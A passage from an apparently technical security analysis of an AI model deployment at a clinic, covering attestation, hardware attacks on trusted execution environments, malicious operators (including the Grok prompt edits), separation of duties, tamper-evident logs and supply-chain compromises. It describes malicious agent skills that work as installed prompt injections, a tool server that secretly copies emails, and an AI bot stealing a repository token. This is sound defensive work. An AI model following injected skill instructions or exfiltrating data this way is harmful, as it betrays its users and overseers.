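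The table shows how the trusted computing base (TCB) changes for properties such as the privacy of the records. For availability, the cloud provider stays in the TCB.

| Part | Ordinary rented machine | Confidential machine |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and hypervisor | In the TCB | Out |
| Cloud staff with root on the host | In the TCB | Out |
| People with physical access to the running server | In the TCB | In the TCB |
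| Processor and GPU hardware | In the TCB | In the TCB |
| Chip makers' security firmware, attestation keys and certificates | Out | In the TCB |
| The verifier and its copy of m* | Out | In the TCB |
| The image, and the people and tools that build it | In the TCB | In the TCB |

Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one", the chip maker. This is probably a good trade for the clinic, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA have more to lose from a hidden flaw than an underpaid system administrator does, and many outside researchers examine their products. But one flaw in a chip maker's design affects all its customers at once.

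### Attestation identifies code without judging it

If one of the clinic's 300 packages is hostile, the contractor will build it into the image and compute m* from the result. The rented machine will then report m*, the verifier will find a match, and the hostile package will receive the database key. As Asad and colleagues put it, the measurement is "identity, not behavior". A TEE also does not prevent prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives by the same route as any legitimate letter.

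A measurement is useful only if someone has good reason to trust the code it identifies. The clinic relies on the contractor's word. Outsiders can check the code themselves if the source is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets the same image and so the same measurement. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that this has not always been possible. Microsoft Azure, for instance, used to run its own closed-source layer beneath the customer's operating system, so customers could not match that layer's measurement to any source code.

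The measurement also covers only what the host loads at launch, so it leaves out files read from disk later, code downloaded over the network and anything that changes while the machine runs. Model weights are usually too large to include in the starting image, which is why the clinic's image contains a hash of them and the gateway must refuse weights that do not match. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites an attack called BadAML that exploited such a gap. The launch measurement left out certain hardware description tables that the host supplies, and a malicious host could use them to run its own code in the virtual machine's kernel.

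Two of the research systems are designed to attest to more than a program's identity. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system reports what a program did, such as fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset. It adds less than 11% overhead to common operations. A regulator could use these reports to check a company's account of how it trained a model without seeing the confidential data. Someone still has to supply trustworthy reference values and decide whether the dataset was good.

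Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, puts a reference monitor inside the TEE. Agents run at the lowest of three privilege levels, and software at a higher level checks their tool calls against a written policy. Neither the agents nor the cloud provider can alter the checking software. This comes closer to what the clinic needs than a TEE alone because it constrains a manipulated model as well as a hostile host. But Omega's protection depends on every component continuing to behave as measured after it passes its integrity check, and it does not cover physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and other indirect signals) or denial of service.

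### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. All three exploit the deterministic memory encryption in current server chips, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address under the same key.

Chip makers chose this design to protect more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers, which could protect only 512 MB. The server version protects up to 1 TB. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the earlier design resisted this class of attack because it varied the encryption with every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

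WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes. An attacker who sees the same ciphertext repeat at an address knows that the same data is back there, and with enough known examples can build a dictionary from ciphertext to data. The dictionary is useful against digital signatures because the secret key determines which table entries the signing software looks up. Each entry the attacker recognises reveals a few bits of the key.

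Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally while the machine starts and later redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, and that it affects both Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE, and AMD's SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4 memory. AMD had added a start-up check against an earlier attack of this type, but Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades it by redirecting addresses only after start-up.

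TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also needs to modify the host's kernel, which the machine's owner can do. The researchers extracted the key used to authenticate attestation reports from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date. On AMD's latest processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a new feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from someone reading the memory bus.

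### A software-only attack on AMD's root secret

Some attacks on TEEs need no access to the hardware. Shen and Qin list several in which a malicious hypervisor corrupts the state of a confidential virtual machine or interferes with the start-up of its protections. AMD usually responds with a firmware or microcode update that has a higher version number. The verifier can then reject older versions, as long as a machine cannot misreport its version.

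AMD defends against that lie with a chain of hashes. Each chip has a secret root seed, s₂₅₅, and computes each lower value by hashing the one above it, as sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ). Firmware with version number v receives a signing key based on s_v. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, someone who takes over old firmware can sign reports for that version and earlier ones but not for later ones.

Shen and Qin defeated this on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. Their first attack, MilanLaunchy, returns the security processor to old, flawed firmware and runs the attacker's code on it. AMD had addressed the underlying flaw in 2021 by raising the version number of the repaired firmware, which should have left an attacker with only a key that careful verifiers reject. Their second attack, BadFuse, recovers the root seed. The chip stopped software from reading the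 fuses that store the seed but let it write to them, which was enough to work out the contents. With s₂₅₅, an attacker can sign reports for every firmware version, including ones AMD has not released yet.

The attack requires root on the host and the ability to rewrite the server's firmware chip, which a remote-management tool can provide. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an adversary with these powers. AMD published a security brief on MilanLaunchy after an embargo ended on 12 May 2026. It replied that its internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary" on BadFuse, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

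That reply is hard to accept, because AMD's answer to the old flaw worked only because an attacker could not obtain keys for newer versions, and BadFuse makes that possible. The damage is limited to one generation, since AMD's later chips also check firmware after decrypting it, which prevents MilanLaunchy. The clinic can protect itself by having its verifier reject reports from Milan chips.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result | Vendor response |
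|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Reads and writes protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to the memory slots | Up to about $1,000 | Intel attestation keys on servers with DDR4 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and a modified host kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and secrets from AMD virtual machines, on servers with DDR5 | Intel: still out of scope; AMD: no mitigation planned |
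| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse (2026) | Root on the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware | No special hardware | Forged AMD reports for any firmware version, on Milan chips | AMD: security brief on MilanLaunchy; no action on BadFuse |

KU Leuven reports the cost of the Battering RAM interposer, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a single range of $50 to $1,000 for the Battering RAM and WireTap interposers.

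### Why a stolen attestation key does more damage

An attacker who reads the memory of one confidential virtual machine gets one customer's secrets. This can still be a disaster if the machine holds a shared secret. Chuang and colleagues attacked a node of Secret Network, a blockchain system for private contracts, and obtained the master key for the whole network. With a working attestation key, an attacker can make any computer pass as a genuine TEE, and customers will send that computer their secrets.

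Suppose the clinic rents an Intel machine in a well-guarded data centre, and a corrupt employee of the provider has root on the host but cannot enter the building. The employee buys a server of the same type, extracts its attestation key at home, and runs the clinic's image on the host as an unprotected virtual machine. He uses the extracted key to sign a report that contains m*, the right firmware version and the verifier's random number. The clinic's verifier accepts the report and sends the database key, which the employee reads from the virtual machine's memory.

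The physical attack took place away from the data centre, so the guards there made no difference. If a verifier accepts every genuine, up-to-date chip of a certain type, the attacker needs a key from only one of them and can choose whichever is easiest to reach. This seriously weakens the argument that physical attacks don't matter to cloud customers because cloud servers are behind locked doors.

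The GPU's attestation report does not protect the clinic. Chuang and colleagues passed the check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while they ran the workload without a TEE.

Recovering from a stolen key is also difficult. Reports signed with it are valid, so they don't reveal the theft, and the key works until the chip maker revokes it or verifiers stop accepting it. Updating a Milan chip's firmware doesn't help, because the attacker can compute the new version's key from a seed fixed in the hardware.

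### Physical attacks and the machine's own owner

Intel, AMD and Arm all treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because such attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm took the same position when the Battering RAM team told the company that the technique might apply to its design.

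The vendors have a reasonable case for the exclusion. They stated it before these attacks appeared, and Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm it was correct. To install an interposer, somebody must open a running server's case, and a cloud provider can guard against that with locks and cameras more easily than a chip maker can by changing the chip. A repair would also be slow. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption of existing chips.

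The Battering RAM paper replies that chip makers introduced memory encryption precisely to counter such threats. Rezabek and colleagues note that memory encryption does protect against a thief who removes a memory module and examines it elsewhere, but that the vendors exclude tampering with a running machine. The fall in the price of such tampering from $170,000 to under $1,000 does not change that exclusion, but it lets many more people carry out the attack.

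The exclusion causes the most trouble when the adversary owns the machine. In a public cloud, one company usually both operates the hypervisor and has custody of the hardware. SEV-SNP protects against the company as operator but relies on it as custodian. That is reasonable if the worry is a hacked hypervisor or a rogue administrator without physical access, but much less so for networks that let anyone join with their own server, provided it can produce a valid attestation report. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, uses Intel TEEs so that participants do not have to trust the people who run its servers. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

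A TEE on the clinic's own premises would have the same weakness. If the clinic bought a confidential server to protect records from its three administrators, the administrators could still open the case. The records would be safer from them in a distant data centre.

Private AI services can add another party, a company that rents confidential machines from a cloud provider and sells access to a model on them, promising that nobody can read the customer's prompts. The company knows where its machines are, but its customers see only an attestation report, which identifies the code and the type of chip but not the location. Some of these services run on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications inside Intel TEEs. Chuang and colleagues used a forged Intel report and a borrowed NVIDIA one to break applications including a dstack-based chat front end for language models. A customer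 who had done all the recommended checks could not have known that the model was running on unprotected hardware.

### Proving where the machine is

Chip makers will not fix the memory bus soon, so researchers have tried to prove that a machine is in a place where nobody will attack it. Chuang and colleagues report that after they disclosed TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began moving to such checks.

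Rezabek and colleagues combine the TEE's report with one from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records what a server loaded when it started. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres. The verifier compares the measurements that should appear in both reports, so an attacker cannot pair a TEE report from a machine at home with a TPM report from a real data centre. The team built a prototype on Intel servers in Google Cloud. The design does not yet work on AMD's chips, which lack the necessary record of what happens after launch.

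The strength of the result depends on how the customer rents the machine. A customer who rents a whole physical server gets evidence from a hardware TPM. On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the TPM is software that the provider controls, so according to the paper, the guarantee depends on the provider's operational integrity.

TEE Anchor is simpler. The organisation that owns the servers signs a certificate for each processor's unique number. The verifier does the normal attestation check, then looks for an owner's certificate with the same number. This would defeat the employee with a server at home, because his stolen key comes with a vendor certificate that names his own processor, which the cloud provider never certified. The owner can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD, and must do so whenever it sells or scraps a server. In Sakurai's tests the extra check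 took about 5 milliseconds, while the TPM reports in Rezabek and colleagues' design take roughly 300 to 550.

Both designs assume that the data-centre operator does not attack its own hardware. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the owner's machines. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the provider's reputation, reasoning that it would lose more business than it could gain from an attack. That argument is persuasive for Google as a company, but less so for a technician who is heavily in debt and able to tamper with the hardware.

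The hardware removes the provider's hypervisor from the TCB, but the clinic must still trust the provider's staff who have physical access to the server. The clinic still gains something, because fewer people can touch its server than could have administered it remotely, and to attack it they have to leave a device inside the machine. But neither proposal addresses flaws in the chip itself. If the provider's certified server has a Milan processor, an administrator with root could use BadFuse to extract its seed remotely, then forge reports showing the same processor number that the provider had signed for.

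## What fails when the operator is malicious and unchecked

The operator of a system is the person or organisation that installs, configures and administers it. A confidential machine can keep a cloud provider's administrators away from the clinic's records, but somebody at the clinic still decides what goes into the image, who may log in and which measurement the verifier accepts. Assumption A3 in the clinic's claim was that the administrators follow the clinic's rules, and none of the controls described so far enforces this.

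An administrator who turns hostile has the same technical powers as an intruder with root. Monitoring software can look for the rule an intruder breaks to get those powers, but the administrator already has them. He also writes the rules, grants the permissions and keeps the log, so he can misuse his powers without breaking any rule the software checks. Suppose he adds a private address to the places the assistant may send records, and marks transfers to it as routine so that no clinician has to approve them. This breaks only his employment contract, which is not part of the policy p that the gateway applies. The gateway computes its verdict D(r, p, s) as before, finds that p now allows the transfer, and sends the record.

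A malicious operator would also be in charge of cleaning up afterwards, and could deliberately do it badly. A separate firewall and backup server limit an intruder, but not an operator who has the passwords to both. Protection against an operator has to come from something the operator does not control, which a small organisation may not have.

### A bad administrator, a stolen account and a bad organisation

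The gateway identifies users only by their accounts, so it cannot distinguish an administrator from a thief using the administrator's account. The two cases still need different defences. A physical login key makes an account harder to steal, and the real administrator may notice a login he did not make and help to lock the thief out. Neither defence works against a hostile administrator. Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions helps in both cases, although a thief might quickly capture both accounts with one convincing fake email.

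An organisation acting as a whole against its users is harder to stop. Suppose the clinic's director tells the administrators to search the assistant's transcripts for patients who might sue. Everyone who would have to approve the search works for the director. One of them may refuse or call a regulator, but otherwise the approval system will record a properly approved request. The patients' protection has to come from outside the clinic, for example from a regulator with a right to inspect it, or from public code and an attestation report that outsiders can check. The patients may not know they need protection. An outside expert quoted in Newsday said that the people in charge of a chatbot can easily manipulate the version of the truth it gives, while users wrongly treat chatbots as judges of what is true.

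### The two changes to Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that answers questions on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator sends to the model along with each conversation. Anyone who can edit that text can change what Grok tells its users without touching the model.

In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder,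 2025). xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

Babuschkin did not name any review that the employee had bypassed. Asking a colleague first seems to have been a custom, not something the software required. He said the system was "working as it should" and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open to users. This is fair as a description of detection, because outsiders could read the instruction and complain, but only after it was already affecting answers.

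The next change came on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. IT-Online reproduces most of xAI's statement, which blamed an "unauthorised modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI said that this violated its internal policies and core values. This time there was a review to bypass. xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes, and it made three promises:

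- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change
- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review
- to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed

xAI did not say who had made the change, what exactly it was or how it had got past review, as VentureBeat pointed out. A company that ordered such a change and then disowned it would leave outsiders with the same evidence as a company with one rogue employee. Users have only xAI's word for which of these happened.

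The promised extra checks are also hard to verify from outside. Two months later, after Grok had posted antisemitic replies and Nazi references, the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company, "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI attributed the posts to an update of "an upstream code path" on 7 July, so reviewing the prompt alone may not have been enough.

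Publication is easier to check, but xAI's was incomplete. xAI had blamed the July incident on an instruction that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this instruction did not appear anywhere in the prompt history xAI had published on GitHub. xAI was copying prompts there by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. The operator would still control the program that publishes, so users would need something like attestation to be sure that the public text is the running text.

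xAI did keep publishing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that its public collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, while Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems. Published prompts give outsiders a way to notice some changes, which is more than most users of chatbots have.

### A theft by an authorised engineer

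An insider can do serious damage without an administrator's powers. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* notes that the job gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. According to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of it to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and its custom networking hardware. By December 2023 he was running his own AI company in China, and that month he downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google.

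Spread over eleven months, 2,000 pages is about six a day. He may have uploaded them in large batches, but that total would not necessarily stand out among the files an engineer handles in a year. Google could hardly have required a colleague's approval each time an engineer opened a document, but requiring it for sending confidential files to an outside account would have disrupted ordinary work far less.

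A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

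Where no control stops an authorised insider, an organisation relies largely on the fear of punishment to deter them. In this case, the insider was sentenced more than four years after the first uploads, far too late for Google to recover its secrets.

### Two keys held by different people

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action among people so that no one can complete it alone. Banks and armies used it long before computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, contains its best-known statement in computer security, under the name "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the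 information. Shostack reprints the passage in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing this out in 1973.

The paper's glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access to something. It is meant to make room for human judgment about whether the access is needed, which discourages abuse. This aim is more modest than that of the two locks, and often more realistic. An administrator who has to type a reason for reading a patient's conversation, and knows that a colleague will see the reason, may decide not to look up his neighbour.

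In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a security policy based on business practice. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their argument that earlier research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected data integrity, which mattered more to companies. Their policy has three elements: separation of duties, an audit trail, and well-formed transactions, which are fixed procedures that people must use to change data instead of editing it freely. *Commercial Security* illustrates separation of duties with a warehouse, where the person who enters new stock must not also check stock out, because he could adjust both entries to hide a theft.

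Both changes to Grok's prompt were failures of integrity that disclosed no secrets. Under Clark and Wilson's policy, the remedy would be a review that employees could not bypass.

### Dividing the clinic's powers

Each of the clinic's three administrators can do everything alone. The table shows one way to divide the five most important powers, assuming the clinic has a manager and a privacy officer without administrator accounts.

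| Power | What one person could do with it alone | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Steer doctors towards a particular drug or supplier | An administrator and a clinician |
| Deploy code | Remove the approval step for outgoing records | The contractor and an administrator who did not write the code |
| Read conversations | Look up a neighbour or a former spouse | An administrator, with a written reason, and the privacy officer |
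| Export the model's weights | Take away whatever further training on patient records has left in them | An administrator and the manager |
| Delete logs | Hide any of the above | Nobody, until a fixed expiry date; the manager and the privacy officer to change the date |

Whoever approves a request should be able to judge it. A clinician can spot a strange medical instruction in a prompt but could not assess 400 lines of changed code. The roles need not be permanent, and any of the three administrators may propose or approve changes as long as nobody approves their own.

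Enforcement is the difficult part, because any administrator can use root access to switch off an approval program that runs on the clinic's server. Moving the program to another machine gives the same power to whoever administers that machine. If the rented confidential machine's image has no administrator logins, the clinic has to guard only the choice of which m* value the verifier accepts. The verifier can require any new value to be signed with two keys, each kept by a different person on a separate device.

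Someone has to maintain the verifier, and an administrator who can log in to it without a second person can remove the two-signature rule. The clinic has to give that job to a person with no other powers over the assistant, or to an outside firm. Whoever does the job could still remove the rule, but an attack would also need the cooperation of someone with power over the assistant, and the two may never have met.

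### How much a second person helps

Suppose a larger organisation has ten administrators, and each has a 1% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. If any one of them can act alone, the system is exposed whenever at least one is hostile:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If two must agree, it is exposed only when at least two are hostile:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.43%

The second approval reduces the chance by a factor of about 22. The reduction is probably larger for deliberate plots, since two hostile administrators must also find each other, and each risks approaching somebody honest. For the clinic's three administrators, the same calculation gives 3.0% and 0.03%.

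The 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends much more on the assumption of independence. The next table keeps the ten administrators and the 1%, and changes one arrangement at a time.

| Arrangement | Chance that the system is exposed |
|---|---|
| Two must agree, with no exceptions | 0.43% |
| Two must agree, but one particular administrator also runs the approval system | 1.3% |
| Two must agree, but there is a separate 1% chance that something turns all ten at once | 1.4% |
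| Two must agree, but the ten work in pairs that share passwords | 9.6% |
| Two must agree, but anyone may act alone in an emergency | 9.6% |

Shared passwords remove the whole benefit of requiring a second administrator's approval, because each administrator can make a request under one name and approve it under another. They also make the record unreliable. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the entity to which a system grants permissions the "unit of accountability", so two people who share an account count as one unit, and the record can't show which of them acted.

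The administrator who runs the approval system can add a false approver, reset a colleague's login or lower the required number of approvals from two to one. The 1% chance that he is malicious then makes up most of the total risk, and hiring more approvers does not reduce that chance.

A single cause, such as the director's order to search the transcripts or malware on all the administrators' laptops, can also compromise all the approvers at once. Requiring three people instead of two would not help in either case. Choosing an approver from another organisation would help with the order, because the director cannot dismiss that person.

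Organisations find emergency access the hardest exception to give up. Suppose the clinic has a 70% chance of reaching each of its three administrators at night. It will reach at least one 97% of the time but at least two only 78% of the time, so a strict two-person rule would delay about one urgent repair in five. Most organisations therefore let one person act alone when something is broken. A hostile administrator can exploit this by waiting for an emergency or causing one. The clinic can reduce the damage by making emergency access expire after an hour and immediately alerting somebody outside the group, but neither measure prevents the misuse.

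The calculation also assumes that honest approvers catch every bad request. If they approve one request in five without reading it, a lone hostile administrator who makes three attempts has a 49% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.8³). A reviewer who catches one attempt may become suspicious, but a hostile change can look like a mistake, and reviewers who find a mistake usually just ask for a correction.

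### Logs that an operator cannot quietly rewrite

Two-person approval leaves the clinic needing a record that a dishonest administrator cannot change afterwards. A common first step is a hash chain. Let e(i) be the i-th log entry and H a hash function. Each entry gets a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones, so anyone who has kept the latest fingerprint can check the entire history by recomputing the chain from the beginning.

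Developers are building such chains into software that supervises AI agents. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a layer that decides whether each action an agent proposes may go ahead. The layer records each decision along with the hash of the previous record. The prototype kept its records in a local file on one workstation and typically wrote each one in under a millisecond, so the time chaining takes is not a reason to leave it out.

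A chain that the operator holds in full gives no protection against the operator. The formula for the fingerprints contains no secret, so an administrator who wants to remove entry 640 from a log of 1,000 can delete it, recompute every fingerprint after it and save the result. An ordinary laptop does this in well under a second. The new chain is consistent, and no examination of the file alone will reveal the change. Signing the fingerprints does not help if the administrator can use the signing key.

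An outside witness solves this problem. Suppose the clinic sends its latest fingerprint to the hospital every midnight, and the hospital stores it with the date. The fingerprint is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the patients. If the administrator later removes entry 640, an auditor who recomputes the chain will get a different value from the hospital's. The auditor can also use the hospital's earlier values to narrow down where the change was made. If the fingerprint for entry 600 still matches and the one for entry 700 does not, the change lies between them.

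The hospital, as witness, protects only the records whose fingerprints it has already received. If the clinic sends a fingerprint at midnight, its administrator has until then to erase anything he did at nine that morning. The clinic should therefore send fingerprints as often as is practical, and the hospital should ask why when one does not arrive. The hospital also has to be independent of the clinic's administrator, because if he has a login there, or a friend who does, he can get both records changed to match.

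Pangolin Scale's *Threat model*, the documentation for a system that runs AI agents, calls a log "tamper-detecting" if the reference fingerprint is stored locally, and "tamper-evident" only if the fingerprint is in outside storage and carries a valid signature. The outside storage is an Amazon service that can be set to prevent anyone, including the account owner, from altering a file before a chosen date. The verification program reads the earliest stored version, so adding a newer forgery does not affect the check. It also takes the public key for checking signatures from a source the auditor already trusts, because a forger could otherwise supply his own key and a matching signature.

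Pangolin Scale says this is weaker than having a separate organisation as witness, a level it has named but not built. Its signatures currently come from a temporary local key that it describes as "demo-grade", and it does not claim to protect against an operator who holds the signing key and signs a record that is already false.

That exclusion applies to every log, however good its witness. A hash chain shows whether anyone changed entries after they were written. It does not stop an administrator from sending a record out of the building, and it cannot show an event that never produced an entry. If the administrator switches off the gateway's logging and copies the patient database, the chain will still be valid but will contain no record of the copying.

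An entry can also be misleading from the start. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting his company in China, an intern used his Google identification card several times so that he seemed to be at the office. If so, the door system recorded each use of the card correctly. A hash chain would have preserved those entries, but they would still have misled anyone who read them as a record of where Ding was.

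A record kept by someone else can expose some of these gaps. If the clinic's log shows 40 referrals in a week and the hospital received 41, the log is missing one. This method works only for events that leave a trace elsewhere, such as a message to the hospital or a large transfer through a firewall that another firm manages, so it would not detect someone reading a patient's conversation on a screen.

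### What a one-person operation can claim

Many AI tools are run by a single developer who rents the server, writes the gateway, holds every password and answers the support emails. This makes separation of duties impossible. A second account in his own name does not provide it, and neither does an AI model that reviews his changes, since he can edit the model's instructions or ignore its verdict.

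The operator can still make useful claims about other adversaries. He can say that strangers on the network cannot read the traffic or log in, as long as he acts honestly and the server's software works as intended. If an outside service stores a fingerprint of the log every night, he can say that others can detect changes to entries more than a day old. He can say that he deletes conversations after 30 days, but his users cannot check this. He can also store files that users encrypt on their own devices, and he cannot read them unless he also supplies the encryption program and changes it.

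While the operator works alone, he should not say that nobody can read his users' conversations, that every change goes through review, or that the log cannot be altered, because all three claims are false.

He may be able to find another developer to hold one of two keys that the verifier requires before it accepts a new image. That developer needs to understand the changes and be willing to refuse them, which is a lot to ask as a favour. Until he finds such a person, the accurate claim is that he can read every conversation and change every rule, and that his users rely on him not to misuse either power.

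## What fails when a software dependency is compromised

Even an operator who works alone relies on hundreds of strangers, who wrote nearly all the code he runs. A dependency is code, a model file, a plugin or an outside service that a system uses but its developers did not write. Assumption A2 in the clinic's claim covers the 300 packages that the gateway loads, and is the one the clinic is least able to check.

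The operating system grants permissions to a running program as a whole, regardless of who wrote each part. When the gateway loads a package, Python puts the package's code into the gateway's own process, with the same memory and user account. A package that formats dates can therefore read the key to the patient database, send network traffic and replace the function that checks the tool allowlist. All 300 packages can do this. The contractor probably chose only a few dozen of them, and the installer fetched the rest because the chosen ones needed them.

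A hostile package starts with only the gateway's permissions, so it matters whether the gateway runs as root or under a restricted account.

### When the code runs

A package can do harm even if no program ever uses it, because Python and its tools execute code at several points.

| Moment | Why code runs | What can set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Some packages include a build script that the installer executes | Installing the package, often with an administrator's permissions |
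| Interpreter start-up | Python reads certain files in its package folder and executes some of their lines | Starting any Python program in that environment |
| Import | Python executes a module's main code when a program first loads it | Starting a program that uses the package |
| Opening a model file | Some formats contain instructions for rebuilding objects, and the loader follows them | Loading the model |

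Packages legitimately use the start-up files to adjust where Python looks for modules, as KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) explains. A hostile package can use the same files to run inside a test, a code editor or the installer.

### Dependencies particular to AI systems

For years, developers who used PyTorch, a popular library for building models, usually saved model weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call almost any function, so opening a hostile pickle file can run a hostile program. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of their layout. PyTorch also added a restricted way of opening the older files, but until version 2.6 a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32434, still let a hostile file run code. Some models also come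 with their own Python files, which the user has to agree to run, and storing the weights safely doesn't protect against hostile code in those files.

Many agents can load skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks, often with scripts. A hostile skill doesn't need any code, because the model may follow harmful instructions written in English, so a scanner that looks for malicious code may find nothing. Such a skill works like a prompt injection that the user has installed on purpose. In February 2026, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, a public collection for the OpenClaw agent. Most included instructions for the user to install an extra program first, which was malware.

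A tool server is a separate program that gives an agent tools, such as sending email. It does not share the gateway's memory, but it receives everything the agent sends it, and its replies go into the model's input. In September 2025 Koi Security described postmark-mcp, an unofficial server for sending email through the Postmark service. Its first 15 versions behaved normally, but the next one added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. If the clinic's assistant sent letters through such a server, the outside address would get a copy of each one, even though the allowlist permitted the action and the clinician approved the right recipient.

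The clinic runs its own model, but many organisations send their questions to a hosted model provider. Although the provider's code does not run on the customer's machine, the provider can read every question and change the model without changing its name. TLS lets the customer verify that it has reached the provider's server, but not which model is answering.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that lets an application call models from many providers through one interface. It often has access to the keys for all those providers, which makes it an attractive target. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that it is downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

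The attack on it began in another project, Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source tool for finding security problems in software. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that an autonomous AI bot stole a privileged token from Trivy's code repository in late February. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials.

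LiteLLM ran the security scanner Trivy automatically in every build. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technical head (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) say this became a disaster for three reasons: the build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM's packages and container images. They currently believe that the compromised scanner read those credentials while checking LiteLLM for security problems.

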